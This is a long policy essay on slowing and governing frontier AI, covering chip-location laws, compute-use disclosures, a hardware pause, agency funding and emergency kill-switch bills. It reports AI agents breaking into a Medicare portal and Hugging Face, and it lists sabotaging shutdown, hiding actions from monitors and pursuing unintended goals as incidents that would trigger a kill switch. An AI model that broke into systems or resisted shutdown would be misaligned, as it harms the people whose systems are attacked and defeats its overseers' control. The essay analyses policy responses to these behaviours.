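The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require companies to verify where their exported chips are. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, in a version that prescribes no tracking technology. Companies could verify locations through inspections or sworn statements instead of signals. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Infobae article adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found in September that signals are also the cheapest.

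The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool that can show customers which country their chips are in.

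In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then have a year to finalise its reporting rules, so they might not be ready until the end of 2027, more than two and a half years after the bill's introduction. Even then, officials would know where a chip was but could not see what it was doing or switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to check that it had a valid licence before connecting.

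### Finding out what the chips are doing

A slowdown that leaves the chips running requires someone to know how companies use them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between activities such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and look for chips that the company has not shown them.

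*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a company could report what it uses its computing power for. The company logs every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long, and converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems then sort the jobs by whether they contribute to "capabilities", which here covers any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Finally, the company publishes the share of compute that went to each category. In an example disclosure, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, while most of the rest runs misuse filters or sits idle.

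Lifland thinks nearly all pacing rules need something like these disclosures, including rules that don't mention compute. To confirm that Anthropic is keeping to its 14-day wait, for example, auditors would have to check that none of its chips is running the new model for research, and that the company isn't using a competitor's newer model or passing its own research through a supposed customer. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait, perhaps nine months.

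Once the disclosures work, a government could cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by about a year. Such estimates usually start from a growth model in which software improves in proportion to research effort but gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easier ideas. Less compute means fewer experiments and fewer AI systems doing research, so progress slows, though by less than the cut in compute.

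Their figure can be roughly reconstructed from an AI Futures Project estimate, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that ten times as much compute makes the explosion about five times as fast. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, which by that estimate makes the explosion 2.8 times slower. An explosion that would have taken seven months would take 19, a gain of a year. If it would have taken three months, the gain is only about five months. The cap therefore gains the least time when the explosion would have been fastest, which is the most alarming case.

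The cap also loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute doubles each year, 15% of the total will equal its old research budget after about two years. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any single detail of their plan.

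Classifying computing jobs is another weak point, because a company can describe an experiment as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then check whether the company had published the work, not whether it was about safety. A company is unlikely to label its best ideas for more capable models as safety research if competitors can then read them. But some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as work that shows how to get around a model's safeguards, and each exception gives companies a way to hide other work.

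Their most ambitious option replaces compute limits with a limit on risk, which independent assessors would estimate. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. That adds up to about 11% over a year, more than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call intolerable. The option would also need risk estimates that nobody can yet make reliably.

### A pause built into the hardware

In early October, more than two dozen researchers from universities in the United States, Britain and Canada published a plan for a "hardwired pause". Under the plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make chips only for inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a question. Training also requires a chip to calculate changes to the model's weights and store the results, and designers can leave out the parts that do this efficiently.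 In the strictest version, they would build an approved model's weights into the chip itself, so that nobody could change them.

Chips that can run only one model already exist, but they lose their value when a better model comes out. The Berkeley professors expect that a pause would make them more attractive, since models would stay current for longer. Until manufacturers had made enough of these chips, governments would have to register the existing ones and monitor them for signs of training. Governments would then phase out the old chips. The pause could last ten years or more, and scientists could still train models openly at internationally supervised sites.

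Fithian says the tools for monitoring existing chips are still in development. He expects countries could manage with imperfect tools at first, because cheating on the necessary scale would be so hard to conceal. His co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, thinks the hardest part may be finding the political will. Their plan assumes that both the United States and China want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has paused.

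Inference-only chips would not stop all progress, because an existing model could still run on them to look for better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inference needs relatively few chips, so governments would have to monitor nearly all chips to be confident that nobody was using a model for forbidden research.

These tools differ in how long they take to prepare and how far they commit a government to slowing down. The lead times for the last three are rough judgements because nobody has used those tools yet.

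| Tool | Lead time | Does it preserve a choice or make one? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | About three months after a law passes, as in California | Preserves it |
| Location checks | Up to a year after the Act passes, and longer for chips already sold | Preserves it |
| Verified compute disclosures | Months for a first version, longer to rule out hidden chips | Preserves it |
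| Cap on capabilities research | Weeks, once the disclosures work | Makes one that companies could reverse quickly |
| Hardwired pause | Probably years | Makes one for about a decade |

Unlike the other options, the hardwired pause would be slow to reverse. Factories that have switched to inference-only chips would need time to switch back, and a country that had scrapped its old chips could not resume training at once. The delay is deliberate, because a pause that anyone could end overnight would do little to reassure a rival. But by the option-value reasoning in the opening section, a step that takes years to undo needs stronger evidence than one that takes weeks. Governments can do the preparatory work, such as counting chips and testing the monitoring tools, without deciding to pause.

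### How the option decays

Controls on compute weaken over time because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The table shows, for three rates of improvement, how many operations it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ today. The middle rate is the estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025).

| Years from now | Threefold a year | 3.5-fold a year | Sixfold a year |
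|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²² |

A reporting rule set at 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss models with the same abilities within a year at any of these rates. Even MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations would no longer prevent the training of models as capable as today's 10²⁶ models after 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 2.6 years if it improves sixfold. This is why MIRI also wants to restrict research into more efficient training.

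The number of chips falls in the same way. If Astra took 100,000 chips, matching it two years later would take about 11,000 at the threefold rate or 2,800 at the sixfold rate, running for the same number of months. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A ten-year pause looks impossible at the threefold rate, since two chips would be enough by the end, but if efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, a cheat would need about 1,700. The Berkeley professors accept that the length of the pause depends on this rate.

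Thresholds based on cost become outdated even faster, because computing also gets cheaper. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold starting in 2027, but the bill fixed the dollar threshold, except for inflation adjustments. If training becomes three times as efficient every year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, matching a $100 million model would cost about $5.7 million after two years.

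In December 2024, less than three months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that matched leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, and the size of the model and its training data imply roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Those figures are about one-eighteenth of the bill's cost threshold and one-thirtieth of its computing threshold. The published cost leaves out earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so DeepSeek spent far more than $5.6 million, but the bill counted only the cost of training the model.

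A threshold of 10²⁶ still identifies the companies building the most capable models, because those models still take enormous training runs. It is much less effective at preventing a particular ability from spreading. To do that, a government has to keep lowering the threshold, which covers more universities and small companies each time.

Other changes could come suddenly. According to *The Closing Window*, control would be difficult to regain if chip production spread to many more factories or if developers learned to train large models across scattered sites. It would be almost impossible to regain if new kinds of AI made the present controls irrelevant.

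The worked example gives a rough estimate of the effect of delay. Suppose that each of the three links now has an 80% chance of holding, and that two years of decay lower the chance of the last one, an effective response, to 60%. Then *q* falls from 0.512 to 0.384, and the expected cost of learning first increases by 6.2, three times the readiness budget.

Slowing down can also make a later failure worse. Forethought objects to Kokotajlo's plan for a deal between the United States and China because it would pause software progress while companies kept adding chips, increasing compute about 100-fold by 2033. If the deal then collapsed, the AI Futures Project's rule implies that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast, so one that would have lasted a year would be over in two weeks. Lifland worries that if governments delay training runs but not research, unused ideas will pile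 up and companies will apply them all at once when training resumes. A cap on research compute slows the build-up of ideas but not of chips. The hardwired pause limits both, which is the best argument for choosing it over the gentler plans.

### Evasion, surveillance and China

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that pacing AI development is harder than nuclear arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't detect them reliably. Satellites could later count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

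That is a strong argument against relying on satellites, and is why Lifland wants auditors inside the companies. Auditors with access to the logs can tell training from inference, at least on the chips they know about. Secret data centres are the larger problem. They are unlikely to get round the controls today, when a frontier training run takes 100,000 chips, but they become more practical as runs need fewer chips.

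Auditors also need someone to act on what they find. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that bank examiners get results because the government can impose serious penalties, and that the monitoring Amodei proposes lacks such penalties. Voluntary disclosures would have the same weakness.

The same access raises fears of surveillance, because a record of every job on every chip could include people's conversations with AI systems and a company's most valuable secrets. Location checks are much less intrusive, since they show roughly where a chip is but not what anyone is doing with it. The published disclosures would contain only percentages, although the auditors would see more. Critics of government power have better reasons to worry about Foster's licensing idea, because an official who can refuse a licence can shut down a company's data centres, whether or not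 the company has done anything dangerous. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would also affect far more than the frontier developers.

Many Americans' main objection is that a slowdown would give China the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies partly depend on American progress, because they train their models on the outputs of American models and may steal algorithms or weights, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. But if an American pause would gain only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a cap that delayed American companies by a year could delay the arrival of dangerous AI by much less.

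Better chip controls may widen the American lead and make a slowdown less risky. But The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the trailing country keeps racing until it fears a catastrophe more, even if its chip supply is cut. On that view, sharing evidence with China about dangerous incidents matters more than Congress's tracking bill. The two measures serve different purposes, though, and a government that has tracked its exports will find it easier to check a later agreement.

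### Entrenchment, and the danger of haste

Pacing could protect the companies that are already ahead. The Berkeley professors admit that if nobody may train a better model, the owners of the best existing ones become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate their prices. A cap on the share of compute each company may use for research also favours the largest, because 15% of OpenAI's compute may be more than a new competitor has in total. A government could exempt small developers, as SB 53 mostly does, and lower the exemption threshold if they came close to the frontier.

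If AI companies agreed among themselves to slow down, American courts might treat the agreement as an illegal deal to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions from competition law offer only partial protection. A government-imposed cap or a new exemption from Congress would be safer for the companies, and the government could attach conditions to protect customers and competitors.

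Officials might also use a tool simply because they have it, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that leaving the tools unbuilt is riskier. He expects rapid progress or further accidents to make politicians try to slow AI soon in any case. If nobody can offer them a sensible method, he thinks they will shut down a company or two, ban new models or order companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Like Winter and Bullock, he fears an overreaction, so he recommends pacing even to people who want AI to advance quickly.

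In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The department used export controls because it had nothing designed for the purpose. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The episode supports Leicht's claim that governments will improvise, though it did not lead to the lasting crackdown he fears.

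Leicht wants three kinds of mechanism ready to use in sequence. Input limits, such as the compute cap, reduce the resources that go into improving AI. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they go further, and speed limits restrict how much progress is allowed in a given period. Input limits are the closest to being ready, because companies can start logging their compute now, but Leicht warns that they are fairly easy to game. A speed limit would target progress itself, but regulators would need a reliable measure of capability to enforce it, and several of the tests that could supply one are already too easy for the best models.

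## Does government capacity last once it is built?

Whichever of these mechanisms a government chooses, officials have to keep it working until a warning comes, which may take years. Preparation is easiest to fund just after a scare, and it becomes easier to cut as people forget the scare. The Strategic National Stockpile, the American government's reserve of emergency medical supplies, shows how much preparation can be lost in a decade.

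During the 2009 flu pandemic, the stockpile sent out about 100 million masks, including roughly three-quarters of its N95 respirators, which filter out most airborne particles. Its managers never replaced most of them. In early March 2020 it held about 12 million usable N95s and 30 million surgical masks, together about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that health officials thought a severe year-long pandemic would require.

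The managers of the US Strategic National Stockpile put off buying masks because they spent their budget, roughly $500 million a year, first on drugs and vaccines against anthrax and smallpox, which expire and have almost no other buyers. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine alone had taken nearly half the budget for most of the previous decade. Putting off masks was defensible in any single year because hospitals could normally buy them from ordinary suppliers, but in 2020 buyers around the world all tried to get them at once.

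Equipment also needs upkeep. A contract to maintain the stockpile's ventilators lapsed in 2019, and about 2,000 of them were unusable when Covid-19 arrived. California had spent more than $200 million from 2006 on mobile hospitals, ventilators and some 50 million respirators. In 2011 it stopped paying for their upkeep, which cost about $6 million a year, or 3% of the purchase price.

Finland maintained its reserves better. Finnish law requires drug manufacturers and importers to hold several months' supply of many medicines. They sell the oldest stock and replace it, so the reserves do not expire. A levy on fuel and electricity funds the country's emergency supply agency, so the agency does not have to compete with schools and roads for money in each year's budget. It had masks to hand out in March 2020. But in its emergency purchases, it bought masks from China that were not good enough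 for hospitals, and its director resigned.

### Money, staff and legal basis

Government AI testers' skills, like the Finnish medicine stocks, are in constant use, but the tests become outdated much faster than masks expire. The best models became too capable for METR's January 2026 tasks within months. That casts doubt on the assumption by IFP, a Washington innovation policy think tank, that government tests can run for many years before they need major updates. A testing body that stops building tests will soon have little to offer, even if it keeps its staff.

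Britain's AISI has the most secure funding. The technology department, DSIT, gave it £66 million in 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million in each of the next four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy 16% less than the 2025/26 one, and AI researchers' pay may well rise faster. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the department. It has no statute of its own, so a minister could reorganise or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

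Its American counterpart is much smaller. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and IFP calculates that a loan from another federal fund brings this to about $15 million. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would cover at most 42 such employees, with nothing left for computing. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version.

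The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). But the total budget of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, would fall by 28%, excluding projects that Congress adds for particular districts. NIST had already lost about 420 employees by May 2025.

CAISI has also lost its leaders. In April the government hired and fired one director within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November carried by La Nación. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

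The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration founded in 2023, has survived one change of president, but with a different purpose. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into what the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called a "pro-innovation" centre. The focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March included spreading American AI through the economy and tracking competition with China. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

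In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from the federal AI testing centre would move to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. Supporters told the Associated Press that this could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics feared that the White House might soften or bury the centre's findings. The move could well make the centre faster in a crisis, but it would also tie the centre more closely to one president. In June a House committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

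The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, and the AI Act then gave it duties that only new legislation can remove. The Commission says the office employs more than 125 people, though many work on research funding and policy rather than enforcement. Its money comes from the Commission's budget and the Digital Europe programme.

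The last column of the table is a judgement about what each body could do with its present powers and resources.

| Body | Legal basis | Money | Within a week of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Part of a ministry | £60 million a year until 2029/30 | Run its own tests on a model the developer shares, and brief ministers |
| CAISSI (US) | Executive decision | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Run a narrower set of tests, and brief the White House |
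| AI Office (EU) | AI Act and a Commission decision | Part of the Commission's budget | Formally demand documents, which would probably arrive later |

The AI Office has the strongest legal position because it can insist on answers from companies, but it probably couldn't examine a model as quickly as AISI, which has the testers and more practice in this kind of testing. AISI, however, depends on companies' cooperation.

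### The American reporting rule

The US government came close to having a legal right to regular information from AI developers. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and gather information from it for national defence. On 11 September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. Developers would report every quarter whether they had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. They would also report the results of their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights.

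Winter and Bullock estimated that this rule would require about five companies to send an occasional email. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports, and some conservatives objected to using a defence production law for this purpose. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed, and the department abandoned the rule.

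Biden could issue the order without Congress, so his successor could cancel it in a day. The department also took more than ten months to publish a proposal. If it had finished the rule by about August 2024, the new administration would probably have needed months of public consultation to repeal it. The rule would also have been safe from the Congressional Review Act, which lets a new Congress quickly overturn rules from the last months of the old one. An executive order can be a good way to start quickly, provided officials use the time it saves to put something more durable in place.

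The risk of cancellation raises the standard a measure has to meet. In the worked example, an even chance that a later president will scrap the readiness programme before the alarm doubles the gain it needs, from about 4 points of *q* to about 8, assuming the money has already been spent by the time it is scrapped. A five-email rule would still pass easily, but an expensive testing programme that rests on an executive order might not.

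### What governments knew in 2026

The first test came in April, when Anthropic itself announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. IFP says the federal government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings that such abilities were close. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other essential systems, still had no access to the model.

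Nobody announced the next incidents in advance. In June, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia could secure its own portal, but it had no inspectors inside OpenAI, an American company, to find out why the agents had broken in or whether they would do it again. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, out-of-control agents came to wide attention only after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including the portal. The portal break-in came a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so a government that understood it at the time could have treated it as a warning.

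That attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | Who learned what | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, publish reports | 46 |

For the first week, no government could have asked its testers to examine the right model, because OpenAI itself did not know that its agents were involved. CAISI's director resigned at about the time OpenAI found out. The detailed public account came from OpenAI and from private investigators working with its cooperation. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, about eight weeks after the attack. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its training on its own initiative.

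Reporting laws would have been of limited help. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. But it defines such incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. The European code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. Here, the report would have been due by about 25 July, just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

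A duty to report also has no effect until somebody notices the incident. Governments could shorten the first nine days by requiring developers to keep logs that link an agent's online actions to the company running it. Victims could then ask a public body to check those logs, instead of waiting for each developer to investigate itself.

### Rehearsals

Two years earlier, in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues had looked for gaps in the federal government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies of this kind: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign state stealing a powerful model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They borrowed the approach from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare without knowing when a threat will come or exactly what it will be.

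In June 2024 CISA ran a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 experts from government agencies and companies worked through an imaginary AI security incident. About 150 people took part in a second exercise that September. The exercises led to a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government should share information about attacks on AI systems. The playbook is voluntary, and it deals mainly with AI as a target or a tool of hackers, so it covers only part of what Wasil and colleagues had in mind.

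CISA then lost about a third of its staff during 2025, according to press reports. A playbook depends heavily on people who know whom to call, so those exercises are probably less useful now. The agency also spent weeks without access to Mythos, which suggests that the exercises had not settled even who should get a dangerous model first.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise Congress. It could help explain an incident to legislators, but it has no laboratory and no right to a company's data. Mandatory federal incident reporting is still only a proposal.

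### A task force and a hotline

Two new bodies were set up in the autumn. On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due in early February 2027 if the count began that day. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the group adopted a charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models.

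According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also covers whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The abandoned reporting rule would already have given officials some related information, such as how developers protected their models. Representative Lori Trahan objects that the force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. So far its role is to coordinate and advise, and the next president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it.

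The other is a line of communication between Washington and Beijing. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House announced. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of talks that month, and that the two sides set the next for 27 November.

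When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication about AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

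The hotline could matter most in a case like the July attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have to decide whether the United States had ordered it. But on the timetable of the Hugging Face attack, the US government would not know the answer for nine days. It can share only what it has found out, so the hotline's value depends partly on reporting duties and investigators that the United States still lacks.

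The two governments have agreed on the channel in principle, but shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, observers quoted by The Straits Times were still asking what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. Having a line also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call that the American defence secretary had requested with his Chinese counterpart.

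Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, had such a habit because they exchanged test messages every hour. American and Chinese officials could similarly compare notes on minor incidents each month. That would keep the line in use and make them agree on what counts as an incident while the stakes are low.

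## Emergency powers: speed against the risk of abuse

Government testers can warn a minister that a model is dangerous but can't make the company switch it off. An emergency power lets officials order a company to halt its work, restrict or hand over a model, or disclose what it knows. Officials can act within hours or days, without first going to a legislature or court. In the worked example, such a power mainly strengthens the last link, an effective response.

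The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how fast such a power can work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide.

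### What existing laws allow

Governments already have several emergency powers, though legislators wrote most of them for other dangers. The last column of the table is a judgement, because no government is known to have used any of these laws to stop a training run.

| Law | When officials may use it | What they may order | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US) | The president thinks national defence needs it | Priority for government work, allocation of facilities, disclosure | Perhaps, indirectly |
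| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | A freeze or ban on dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Probably not a domestic one |
| Export Control Reform Act (US) | An export could harm national security or foreign policy | A licence requirement | No, but it can exclude foreign staff |
| AI Act (EU) | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Probably not before release |
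| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Serious damage is happening or imminent, and the need is urgent | Almost anything Parliament could enact | Yes, inside Britain |

The Defense Production Act lets the president put government contracts ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president could therefore make a data centre run a defence job on chips that a developer had reserved for training. It is less clear that he could forbid the training, because the Act is mainly for getting things made. The Act also lets him demand information, which was the disputed basis of Biden's reporting rule. The original Act allowed the president to seize property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

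The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions, requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. It therefore fits a foreign company's purchase of computing time much better than an American company's own research. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that IEEPA is an even weaker basis for the June order than export controls, partly because the law's exception for "informational materials" might cover a model's answers. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in February 2026, when it ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

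Lawyers disagree about the export controls that the Commerce Department actually used. The department can send a company a letter requiring a licence for a particular export, without public consultation, and has blocked sales of advanced chips to China this way. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Rozenshtein thinks this rule could plausibly justify restricting access to a model's weights, but ordinary users never receive the weights. He suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyberweapon.

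The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter targeted the models, not particular answers. In 2016 the department said that a technology is not released just because someone could access it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered almost every foreigner. The department could argue that access gives away part of the technology because foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers. But in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted whether existing law covered it.

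Only the European Union wrote its power specifically for AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Oddly, the AI Act sets a more explicit test for the milder step of demanding new safeguards against a systemic risk, which requires an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern. For a withdrawal, the Act requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases.

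The AI Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably cannot stop a training run. This is arguable, because the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks that arise during development. The Commission can threaten to keep the finished model out of Europe, but that threat matters less to a developer that wants the model mainly for its own research.

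Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes furthest. It lets ministers make emergency regulations if something has happened, or is about to happen, that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The regulations can ban activities and confiscate property, so they could close a data centre during a training run. They must be proportionate, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid-19. They would struggle to meet the Act's test for an emergency in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show that the risk from a model is high. The powers also don't cover data centres abroad, such as those in Texas.

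### Kill switches in Congress

Some members of Congress want an emergency power specifically for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

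Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than the government, would carry out the order, and officials could then check its compliance through audits and inspections. The secretary would first have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended AI conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would count, as would a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. The response would have to be proportionate, and could start with limiting users or disabling a single ability.

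The bill might well not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill would also not cover a model still in training, because the company does not yet offer it to others. In addition, the bill applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this requirement could exempt a new model in its first months, when people know least about it.

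A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. One with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to hold out for some time. The secretary would act through CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which has lost many of its staff. Unless Congress also rebuilds the agency, the government will have too few people to judge whether to use its power to stop a model.

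The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave control of an AI kill switch with the companies. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed the bill through the Senate on 16 September. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because a study could cause more delay. The bill gives officials little power to abuse, but also no way to deal with a company that won't use its switch.

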